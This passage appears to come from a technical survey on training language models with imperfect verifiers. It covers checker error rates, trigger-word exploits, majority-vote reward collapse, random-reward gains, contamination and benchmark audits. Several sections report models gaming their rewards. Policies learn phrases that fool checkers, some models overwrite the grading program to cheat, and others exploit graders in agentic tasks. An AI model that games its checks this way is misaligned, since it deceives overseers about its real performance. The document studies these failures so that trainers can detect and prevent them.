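Let *a* be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that pass, and *b* the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that fail. Suppose the errors are random, so that these rates are the same for every answer, and the policy gets a fraction *s* of its answers right. Then:

average reward = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + (1 − a − b)s

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same relation for single answers. The constant *a* has no slope, and GRPO removes it anyway by subtracting the group mean. What remains is the true signal multiplied by:

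J = 1 − a − b

A perfect checker has a J of 1. If J is 0, right and wrong answers pass equally often and there is nothing to learn. If J is negative, wrong answers pass more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the update but not its average direction within this simple picture.)

*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, treats a policy as a population of right and wrong ways of reasoning, whose shares grow or shrink as in natural selection. In the simplest model of this kind, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer rises at a rate proportional to J. Training reaches the same endpoint in each case, but going from 20 per cent right to 80 per cent takes twice as long with a J of 0.5 as with a perfect checker, and ten times as long with a J of 0.1.

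That changes if the trainer adds a KL penalty. Under a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the answer's average reward. If the checker's errors are random, *r* is only J higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, so the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of e^(J/λ) and then stop rising. If the policy starts at 20 per cent right and λ is 0.5, it reaches 65 per cent with a perfect checker and 40 per cent with a checker whose J is 0.5. More training doesn't close this gap, but a weaker penalty nearly does. With λ = 0.1, the two figures are above 99.9 and 97 per cent.

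False positives also do more harm than false negatives at the same J, at least when right answers are rare. Suppose 10 answers in 1,000 are right. A checker whose only error is to reject 40 per cent of right answers rewards 6 answers, all right. A checker whose only error is to accept 40 per cent of wrong answers rewards 406, of which 396 are wrong. Both have a J of 0.6, but the second gives a much more erratic gradient. In code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, a J of 0.3 gave a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Training without these errors gave 20.8.

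### Measuring J

Models usually accept too many wrong answers, but AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, is an exception. On one set of test answers, it accepted only 2.0 per cent of the wrong ones but rejected 39.2 per cent of the right ones. Its J on this set was 1 − 0.020 − 0.392, or 0.59.

This calculation is easy to get wrong. Cai and colleagues ran a rule and a model judge on 500 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the MATH-500 test problems. The rule made 52 false negatives (10.4 per cent of all 500 answers) and no false positives. The judge made 81 false negatives (16.2 per cent) and 168 false positives (33.6 per cent). Putting these shares of all 500 answers into the formula gives a J of 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the judge.

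But *a* is a share of the wrong answers and *b* a share of the right ones, so both denominators are smaller than 500. Before training, the model gets about 52 per cent of these problems right. If that was also true of this sample, 260 answers were right and 240 wrong. On that assumption, the rule failed 20 per cent of the right answers, giving it a J of 0.80. The judge failed 31 per cent of the right answers and passed 70 per cent of the wrong ones, giving it a J of −0.01. With these error counts, the judge's J can't be above 0.04 however many of the 500 answers were right.

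In the same paper, all four models scored lower on average across six maths tests when trained on a model judge than when trained on the rule. With the judge, a small Llama model fell from 12.6 to 8.7 per cent, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 25.2 to 29.6 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent with the rule. A judge with a J of zero shouldn't have helped at all, so either the judge did better on the training problems than on those 500 answers, or some of the rise did not depend on which answers it rewarded.

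A trainer can estimate J by having a trusted marker grade samples of accepted and rejected answers. Suppose a checker accepts 600 answers in 1,000, and the marker finds that 5 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong and 20 per cent of the rejected ones are right. That makes 30 false positives and 80 false negatives, out of 350 wrong answers and 650 right ones. So *b* is 80/650, or 12 per cent, *a* is 30/350, or 9 per cent, and J is 0.79.

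The sample has to come from the policy in training, and the trainer should repeat the measurement as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge, working without an answer key, that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49 per cent of right answers on hard problems, compared with 0.6 per cent on easy ones.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

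A policy can learn to exploit a checker's errors when they are systematic rather than random. For example, if a checker passes wrong answers whenever they contain a certain word, the policy can learn to use that word, and the false-positive rate rises during training. J measured at the start of training is then a poor predictor of the outcome.

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate random errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 maths problems and reversed every mark for a random 40 per cent of the problems, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. This reduced J to 0.2. The model started at about 5 per cent on MATH-500 and still peaked at 72.0, compared with 75.9 with correct marks. When half of the problems were reversed, J was 0 and training failed, as the formula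 predicts.

A second experiment in the paper makes that tolerance less impressive. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases typical of careful reasoning and didn't check its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2 per cent, then fell as the model kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of space. If such a reward can do almost as well as a perfect checker, much of the improvement must come from abilities the model already had. Other models start with weaker abilities. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same set-up when marks were reversed on only 30 per cent of problems, even though J was 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning, since it also did poorly with correct marks.

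How the errors are spread within a group also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, whose results are in the survey, found that reversing whole groups of marks up to 15 per cent of the time lowered scores by less than 2 points, but reversing 10 per cent of individual marks lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Lv and colleagues had expected individual errors to be milder. They may not be, and one possible reason is GRPO's arithmetic. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing all the marks leaves them equal, so the group still has no effect. If each mark instead has a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one answer gets a different mark from the rest, and the update then lowers the probability of a right answer.

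Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors that a policy can trigger. They trained models to add and subtract lists of decimal numbers, a task for which a perfect checker exists, and planted one type of error at a time. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which started at 20.6 per cent, ended up as follows:

| Error in the checker during training | Accuracy on new sums (%) |
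|---|---|
| None | 85.6 |
| Half of wrong answers pass, at random | 82.2 |
| Half of right answers fail, at random | 84.1 |
| Right answers fail if they use a common formatting mark | 85.2 |
| Wrong answers pass if they are within 10 per cent of the right number | 69.2 |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3 |
| Any answer containing "python" passes | 0.6 |

The two trigger words had such different effects because rewarding a word also rewards the habit that comes with it. A model that opens with "Certainly" then does the sum as usual. A model that uses the word "python" writes something like a program and then invents its output, which is nearly always wrong. Once every answer contains the trigger, they all pass, and GRPO, which learns from differences in reward between answers, gives the model no signal to drop the habit.

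Egashira and colleagues measured this with the conditional advantage, which is each answer's advantage under the perfect checker, averaged over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means these answers are better than usual. They then trained OLMo3-7B separately for each of several dozen three-word triggers. "To the result", with a conditional advantage of 0.27, appeared in 12.1 per cent of answers at the start, and accuracy levelled off at 68 per cent. "Reason step by", with −0.13, appeared in 12.8 per cent, and accuracy collapsed to 2 per cent. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9 per cent of answers. The model stopped using it and reached 89 per cent accuracy.

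In the run that collapsed, the checker passed at most about 15 per cent of wrong answers at the start, so J was at least 0.85. Random false positives at more than three times that rate lowered the same model's score by only 6 points. A checker with a lower error rate can also produce worse models. When the checker accepted approximate answers on only one side of the right number, it passed fewer wrong answers than when it allowed errors on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse.

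False negatives were mostly harmless, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker failed every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual, but with a delay. Random false negatives sometimes did more harm. When the checker randomly failed half of the right answers, OLMo3-7B ended at 80.0 per cent instead of 93.5.

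These errors were planted in a simple task, and a trigger only matters if the policy produces it. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never used the word "python" in this task, so that trigger had no effect on it. But the pattern was the same with three training algorithms, across repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Reward hacking outside the laboratory task

Real checkers have triggers too. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on scores from a judge that could be fooled by empty phrases, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs turned into one such phrase. In other experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 out of 10 training runs that used a judge's scores as the reward collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into blank answers.

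Some flawed checkers cause no such trouble. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), also in the survey, compared training on incomplete unit tests with training on more complete ones. The incomplete tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.2, so the extra reward was a measurement error that did not harm the model. The number of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy evidently had not learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

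DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for its R1 reasoning model in 2025 because such rules are hard to hack. Gupta and Joshi think this was sound because rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Egashira and colleagues note that the developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 reasoning model, reported that errors in the checker for code made training less effective. Models that can use tools and files can still exploit either kind of checker. In a test of 13 leading models on such tasks, between 0 and 22 per cent of attempts exploited the grading program, depending on the model.

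A model can also learn to cheat from its training examples. Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on another model's solutions, 1.2 per cent of which cheated. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without those examples, two learned to cheat on their own.

Some systematic errors give the model nothing to exploit. Zhu and Kang replaced entries in the answer key with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. The damage did depend on the error rate here, with accuracy falling by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's structure determines the type of outcome and its rate determines how severe that outcome is. This fits most of the evidence, although the loss from random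 errors also varies widely between models. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, using a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most used mathematics problems. Llama's behaviour in the experiments above shows that results from Qwen don't always transfer to other models. Several main findings rest on a single run. The survey also found no training experiments on long tasks in which a model takes many actions, although these tasks give a policy the most opportunities to interfere with its checker.

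### When a model marks its own answers

Without an answer key, a trainer can sample many answers from the policy, treat the most common one as correct and reward the answers that match it. This majority-vote reward requires almost no resources and can work surprisingly well for a while. Zuo and colleagues used it to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

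At the start of their training, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were. Suppose, for example, that out of 100 answers to a hard question, 5 give the same wrong number, 3 are right, and the other 92 are all different and wrong. The vote rewards the 5 wrong answers and fails the 3 right ones, but it correctly gives 0 to the other 92.

The 92 per cent figure is therefore misleading. On that question, every right answer fails and about 5 per cent of the wrong ones pass, so J is −0.05 and the update moves the policy in the wrong direction. The policy learns something true only from questions where the majority is already right. On the others, each update makes the most common wrong answer more common, and so more likely to win the next vote.

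The reward can't reveal this because it measures agreement, so a policy that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the maximum reward. In one run in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarise, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. All the self-generated rewards in that study eventually caused collapse on large training sets, even with the most stable settings. The gains came from small sets of questions or short training.

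Average accuracy can also hide a loss of ability. In a study of three models, average accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose, but the models could no longer solve 21.6 per cent of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7 per cent.

A little outside checking helps a lot. When researchers rewarded the majority answer only if Lean could verify a proof of it, the average score over nine tests was 35.40 per cent, compared with 35.56 per cent with a true answer key. In another study, correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the trainer chose those problems carefully, but not when they were picked at random.

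### What to do about a faulty checker

No remedy in the survey works on every type of error, and most studies tested just one type. Only seven studies tested a defence against triggers during training.

| Remedy | Error in the tests | Effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the gradient | Random errors and some that depend on format | 1 to 3 points over a rule with its natural errors | Fails if the key contains the model's own mistakes; no tests on triggers |
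| Second opinion on rejected answers | Rules that fail right answers | 2 to 3 points | May add false positives |
| Retraining the judge on known triggers | Triggers that fool a judge | Prevented all eight collapses | Some new triggers still work |
| Repairing tests and answer keys | Wrong keys, incomplete tests | Removed about half of wrongly accepted programs in one study | Covers only what somebody inspects |
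| Occasional trusted marking | Planted triggers | Prevented collapse if frequent enough | The policy keeps using the trigger |

Gradient correction uses the checker's error rates to adjust its marks. Suppose the checker passes a wrong answer with probability *a* = 0.1 and fails a right answer with probability *b* = 0.2, so that J = 1 − *a* − *b* = 0.7. One method from Cai and colleagues replaces each mark *r* with (*r* − *a*)/J, which turns a pass (1) into 1.286 and a fail (0) into −0.143. A right answer then gets an average reward of 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and a wrong answer gets 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect checker would give, but dividing by J makes the gradient very noisy when J is small.

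Their other method needs only the false-negative rate, *b*, which is 0.2 here. It gives a pass a weight of *b* and a fail a weight of *b* − 1, or −0.8. The weights average 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training improves the policy by making wrong answers less common. To estimate *b*, Cai and colleagues sent about a tenth of the answers the rule rejected to TinyV, a small language model that looks for right answers among them. Across four models, this method scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the rule alone.

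It is a little puzzling that either method helps. Both only shift and rescale the marks, and GRPO would undo that exactly if it standardised the adjusted marks within each group, so Cai and colleagues skip that step. Under random errors, the uncorrected gradient already points in the right direction on average, and Egashira and colleagues regard the correction as effectively a change in step size. But in one test where the planted errors depended on an answer's format, training without correction lowered the average score from 20.3 per cent to 17.6, while training with the second method raised it to 31.9. J was positive for every format, so under the simple theory both should have improved the score. Most likely, parts of the training set-up that the theory leaves out, such as the standardisation and the limits on each update, matter more than the gradient's average direction.

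Correction also assumes that the errors are unrelated to how the model answers. When Zhu and Kang filled the answer key with the model's own mistakes, the second method failed even with the true error rates, but rechecking the key worked.

Better checkers give smaller gains than their accuracy suggests. Using TinyV to rescue right answers that a rule had rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6 per cent. xVerify marks a fixed set of answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker, but it added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers also doesn't show how well it handles triggers, which are tokens that make it accept wrong answers. Li, Wu and Liu searched for triggers and retrained the judge on them, which cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42. A new search still found triggers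 that worked 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

Repairing the tests is often cheaper. One automated repair system fixed 9 of 11 faulty coding tasks for a total of $3.60. Trainers can also find many faults before training by sampling 16 programs for each task and looking for incorrect ones that pass the tests. This catches faults that the starting policy already triggers, but a policy may discover others later.

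Trusted marking means using an accurate but resource-intensive checker for some of the training steps and a less accurate one for the rest. With triggers that only made training level off, Egashira and colleagues found that one trusted step in ten was enough for the model to keep improving. With the trigger "python", one trusted step in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it took one in two. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The less accurate checker then passed close to 100 per cent of answers, whatever their quality, so the steps that used it had almost no effect on the policy and the model learned mainly from the trusted steps. The trainer could also no longer use that checker's score to measure progress.

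## Checking that a measured gain is real

When a checker passes nearly every answer, the trainer needs other evidence that the model has improved. A higher test score isn't enough, because the model may only have learned to finish its answers in time or may have seen the test problems during pretraining. The first of the six checks below can stop a bad run early, and the last matters more the longer people use the same test.

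### Plot the reward beside an independent measure

The trainer sets aside a few hundred problems that the policy never trains on, grades the policy's answers to them at regular intervals, and plots the scores beside the training reward. This resembles early stopping with a validation set, but the held-out problems also need a different judge from the one used in training. If the same judge grades both sets, an empty phrase that wrongly raises the score in training will also raise it in the test.

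If the reward keeps rising while the independent measure levels off (a plateau), more training mostly wastes computation. If the independent measure falls while the reward rises (a divergence), more training makes the model worse, so the trainer should go back to an earlier saved copy.

Gupta and Joshi collect examples of both. Helff and colleagues trained models to find a logical rule that sorts examples into groups. The checker tested only whether each example ended up in the right group, and the models learned to list the examples with their labels instead of stating a rule. From about step 250, the reward rose while a stricter measure stalled. Ye and colleagues report that in a run with majority-vote rewards, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent as the reward rose.

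The trainer has to keep plotting the results until the run ends, because cheating can start late. Wu and Tang gave models the chance to overwrite the program that marked their work. The early attempts failed and the models returned to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9 per cent of its outputs and solving 1.2 per cent of the programming problems.

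A second judge can share the first one's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues trained policies on scores from judges that reason before scoring, and the resulting outputs also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge that was supposed to provide the trusted score, so the training and trusted scores would have risen together. Rephrasing the answers is a useful extra test. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy using rewards from a model that scores each step of a solution, then reworded the policy's answers. This removed 43 per cent of the gain in reward, so much of that gain had depended on wording.

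### Train a copy on random rewards

If both curves rise, the model probably scores better, but the reward may not be the reason. The trainer can test this by repeating the run with each answer's reward decided by a coin toss, keeping everything else the same. If the score also rises in the second run, that gain can't come from information in the reward.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared correct and random rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Correct rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The difference of 7.7 points looks like a better estimate of what the correct answers added than the full 29.1 points, which a trainer would have credited to them without the random-reward run.

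In theory, random rewards shouldn't help, because a coin toss has a J of 0. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the gain.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits each GRPO update. Once a token's probability has moved more than about 20 per cent from its earlier value, GRPO ignores rewards that would push it further. Inside these limits, random pushes up and down cancel on average. Outside them, only pushes back towards the earlier value count. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can pass either. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only bias it upwards. Clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to reason by writing code that they don't run, and spurious rewards raised the share of answers that did this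 from 65 to over 90 per cent.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping is too rare to explain the gain. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unclipped part averages to zero, while a small bias from clipping can add up over many steps. Their experiments are more convincing, because the model often still improved without clipping and its accuracy sometimes fell with it.

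They propose model strength as the explanation instead. If *n* answers out of a group of *G* are right, the total advantage given to the right answers is lower under random rewards than under correct ones by an average of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*. In a group of 16, this loss is 4 when 8 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. In their experiments, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps of unclipped training, before its gradients became unstable, while a smaller Qwen maths model did not make similar gains. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 answers are right. And it equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have given, so the formula explains why a strong model has little to lose, but not why it improves.

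The third explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that random rewards help Qwen retrieve answers it has memorised. The improved Llama model doesn't rule this out, since Chen and colleagues note that both the model it was built from and the model that taught it show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

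Two studies from 2026 suggest that each of these explanations is incomplete. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. Random rewards on a narrow set of 100 maths problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores, but on 10,000 varied chat prompts they barely changed one maths score and lowered another. With OLMo 3, even the narrow set reduced accuracy on grade-school maths from 86 to about 32 per cent, while scores for general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only two or three points. Clay and colleagues suggest that a narrow set makes a model more certain of the answers it already tends to give, which helps only if those answers are usually right. The narrow set also repeated each problem far more often, so the experiment doesn't separate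 the effect of narrowness from that of repetition.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, and contamination can't fully explain those gains. They also trained two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same two sets of answers with identical random rewards. The later copy gained an average of 4.5 points from one set and 13.7 from the other, compared with 0.6 and 2.9 for the earlier copy. Chen and colleagues' explanation relies on the quality of the sampled answers, but that was the same for both copies, so something else about the later copy must matter.

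In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, some runs improved greatly on real problems, the best from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When the whole prompt was random, no run rose above 23 per cent. Since the prompts contained no questions to learn from, training probably strengthened a general way of responding to maths instructions. Mao and colleagues concede that it may only have made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already give.

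The cause is still unknown, and some researchers doubt that the effect exists. Oertell and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed much of the reported gain to the evaluation. But with enough runs, a trainer can use the comparison without knowing the cause. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, the average gain of 26.8 points came from four runs out of eight. At other points in the same stage of pretraining, the average effect ranged from a gain of that size to a loss of 11.8 points.

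The original model also needs a fair test. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format greatly lowered the original model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the model could do without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

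### Test new problems and another model family

Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving models the first 60 per cent of each problem's text and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

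When given 80 per cent of each problem, both models completed 5 per cent of the new ones exactly, presumably because the last few words of a maths question are often predictable. The trainer should therefore show the model less of each problem and compare the result with its score on problems that can't have been in its training data. Even a score of zero doesn't prove that a test is clean, since a model might remember a solution without remembering the exact wording of the question.

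New problems avoid much of this uncertainty. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems. A trainer can also use a program to generate problems. Wu and colleagues combined random numbers into calculations of up to 20 steps, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

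They took this as evidence that contamination had caused the earlier gains. That conclusion is too strong given the later results of Mao and colleagues, who also used generated problems but with a different model and an easier kind of arithmetic. A new test rules out memorised answers as an explanation for a gain, but not better formatting or a habit that happens to suit the task.

Comparing which questions improve under different rewards can help show what caused a gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a small gain on LiveMathBench after training on spurious rewards, but the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. When the improved questions overlap like this, the answer key probably did not cause those improvements.

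A gain can also depend on a quirk of the model tested. The same paper found signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B as well as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but none in Llama or OLMo, so testing a second Qwen model may only repeat the problem. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards that helped Qwen often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2. If a method works on two families with different pretraining data, its gains are less likely to come from a quirk of one of them.

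### Count the problems gained and lost

A model's average accuracy can rise while it loses the ability to solve many problems. Suppose a model gets each of 100 problems right on 30 per cent of attempts. After training, it always solves 40 of them and never solves the other 60. Its average accuracy has risen from 30 to 40 per cent, but the number of problems it solves at least once in 16 attempts has fallen from nearly all 100 to 40.

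This second measure is called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A high pass@*k* is meaningful only if guessing rarely works. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99 per cent of the time.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks down by model the hidden loss mentioned earlier, in which three models trained on their own majority votes lost 21.6 per cent of the problems and learned 0.7 per cent. On MATH-500, a small Llama model lost 53.8 per cent of the problems and learned 0.2 per cent, while Qwen3-4B lost 0.8 per cent and learned 0.4 per cent. Llama's average accuracy still held up, so it must have improved on problems it could already partly solve, and the count of newly learned problems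 leaves out those gains. The trainer can tell from the counts that something went wrong, but also needs to know how much accuracy changed on each problem.

Majority-vote training can do better on problems outside the training set. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tested a model on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which were in its training set. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of them, and 20 steps of training corrected some of these. The paper also reports that methods without an answer key recovered most of the gain from training with one. A short run tested on held-out problems can therefore appear successful, while a longer run lowers accuracy on the problems it trains on.

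Chance also moves problems between the two lists. If an unchanged model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem and takes the test twice, with one attempt per problem, it will appear to lose about a quarter of the problems and learn another quarter. The trainer should have the model attempt each problem many times and look for a clear difference between losses and gains.

Reinforcement learning sometimes raises success over many attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) counted the AIME problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the number from 22 to 25 on the 2024 and 2025 exams, and from 14 to 23 on the 2022 and 2023 exams. This doesn't prove that the model learned new mathematics, because training may only have made it more likely to find solutions that the original model would reach in several hundred attempts.

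*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined problems that the original model rarely solved. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 24 per cent of the hard training problems at least once, and 44 per cent when each answer could run to 16,000 tokens. A longer limit alone can look like a large gain in ability, so the trainer has to give the original and trained models the same limit. When training rewarded a success on a hard problem, the model got better at that problem but not at the held-out ones. Showing the model a teacher's derivations raised success from 12 to 59 per cent on the problems they covered, but did not improve success on similar problems.

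More detailed rewards can teach a model to do something it rarely did before. Clay and colleagues trained a Qwen model on a single AIME problem that it solved in 3.9 per cent of attempts. A pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10.2 per cent, and a reward that also gave credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2 per cent. But those steps came from a known solution, and the test used the same problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model became better at anything else.

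### Audit the test itself

If a test's error rates are the same for both models, the errors make a real gain look smaller. When the test passes a share *a* of wrong answers and fails a share *b* of right ones, the measured accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s*, where *s* is the true accuracy. With *a* at 5 per cent and *b* at 15 per cent, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8. A false gain requires the error rates to change between the two models. For example, if training leaves true accuracy at 50 per cent but raises the false-positive rate *a* from 5 to 20 per cent, the measured accuracy rises by 7.5 points.

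SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair faults in real programs, but its tests reject some correct repairs and accept some incorrect ones. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those audited (82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorised the published repair is more likely to write the particular solution that a faulty test accepts. An audit by Rajan, which Gupta and Joshi include, found that for 28.5 per cent of the sampled problems, an incorrect repair passed the tests.

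The score also depends on the program that reads the answers, because two programs can grade the same response differently. Gupta and Joshi cite differences of up to 10 points on MATH from changing only how the final answer is extracted, more than the 7.7-point gap between correct and random rewards. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a step in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math that looks for a letter elsewhere in the text when a multiple-choice answer isn't one of the options A to E.

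A measured result can also depend on how evaluators score cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

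Suppose that in 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the evaluator leaves out the attempts with cheating, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate puts the tasks beyond the model's time horizon. METR also considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher estimates are weak evidence of how long a task the model can manage.

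To audit a test, the trainer can read perhaps 50 passed and 50 failed answers from the model before training, and the same number afterwards. Reading only the trained model's answers would reveal errors but not whether they had become more common. Where cheating is possible, reporting the score under each scoring rule shows readers how much the result depends on the rule.

### Limit how often a test guides a choice

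A test measures new ability only if nobody has used its results to choose the model. Otherwise luck inflates the chosen model's score, as it did for the best of the randomly altered copies. The effect is larger on a short test. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the best will typically score about 54 per cent on a test of 500 problems and about 67 per cent on 30 AIME problems.

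Repeated use of a test can reveal information about its answers as well as reward luck. For example, someone could fill in 100 answer sheets for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, submit them all, and reverse every answer on each sheet that scores below half. The sheets would then average about 51.3 per cent. A new sheet that answers each question with the majority vote of those 100 would score about 60 per cent, even though nobody had read the questions. On 1,000 new questions it would do no better than a coin. Each score revealed a little about the right answers, and the vote combined that information, much as evolution strategies combine the scores of random changes into one update.

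In one comparison using random rewards, Mao and colleagues trained 16 copies of a model that initially scored 13.5 per cent. After training, the copies averaged 18.0 per cent, but the best scored 80.0 per cent. That copy may well be good at the task, but selecting it requires the correct answers, so anyone who does so can't claim that random rewards alone produced the result.

In practice, reuse has done less damage than these examples suggest, at least on large tests. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test, which they attributed to slightly harder images. Models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and by a larger margin, whereas overfitting to the old test would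 have made the margin smaller. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) examined more than 100 public competitions and found little evidence of serious overfitting to reused tests.

The test set's size helps explain this. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so luck would raise the score of the best of 1,000 equally good models by less than one percentage point. Many recent reasoning tests have between 30 and 500 problems, which makes a separate test set for the final measurement much more important. The trainer should also report how many models they tried, and both the average and the best result over repeated runs.

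### From observation to next check

| Observation | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises but the independent measure stays level | The policy exploits the checker, or the checker's errors inflate the reward | Read recently rewarded answers and have a trusted marker grade them |
| The reward rises and the independent measure falls | The policy has learned a harmful way to earn reward | Go back to an earlier copy and repair the checker before training again |
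| Random rewards give nearly the same gain | Better formatting, a strengthened habit or memorised answers | Retest the original model with a better prompt and the same length limit |
| The gain appears on an old test but not on a new one | Contamination, or a harder new test | Give the model partial problems and compare the original model's scores on both tests |
| Only one model family improves | Something specific to that family's pretraining | Repeat the random-reward run in a second family |
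| The average rises but pass@*k* falls | The policy has stopped producing some right answers | List the lost problems and test earlier saved copies |
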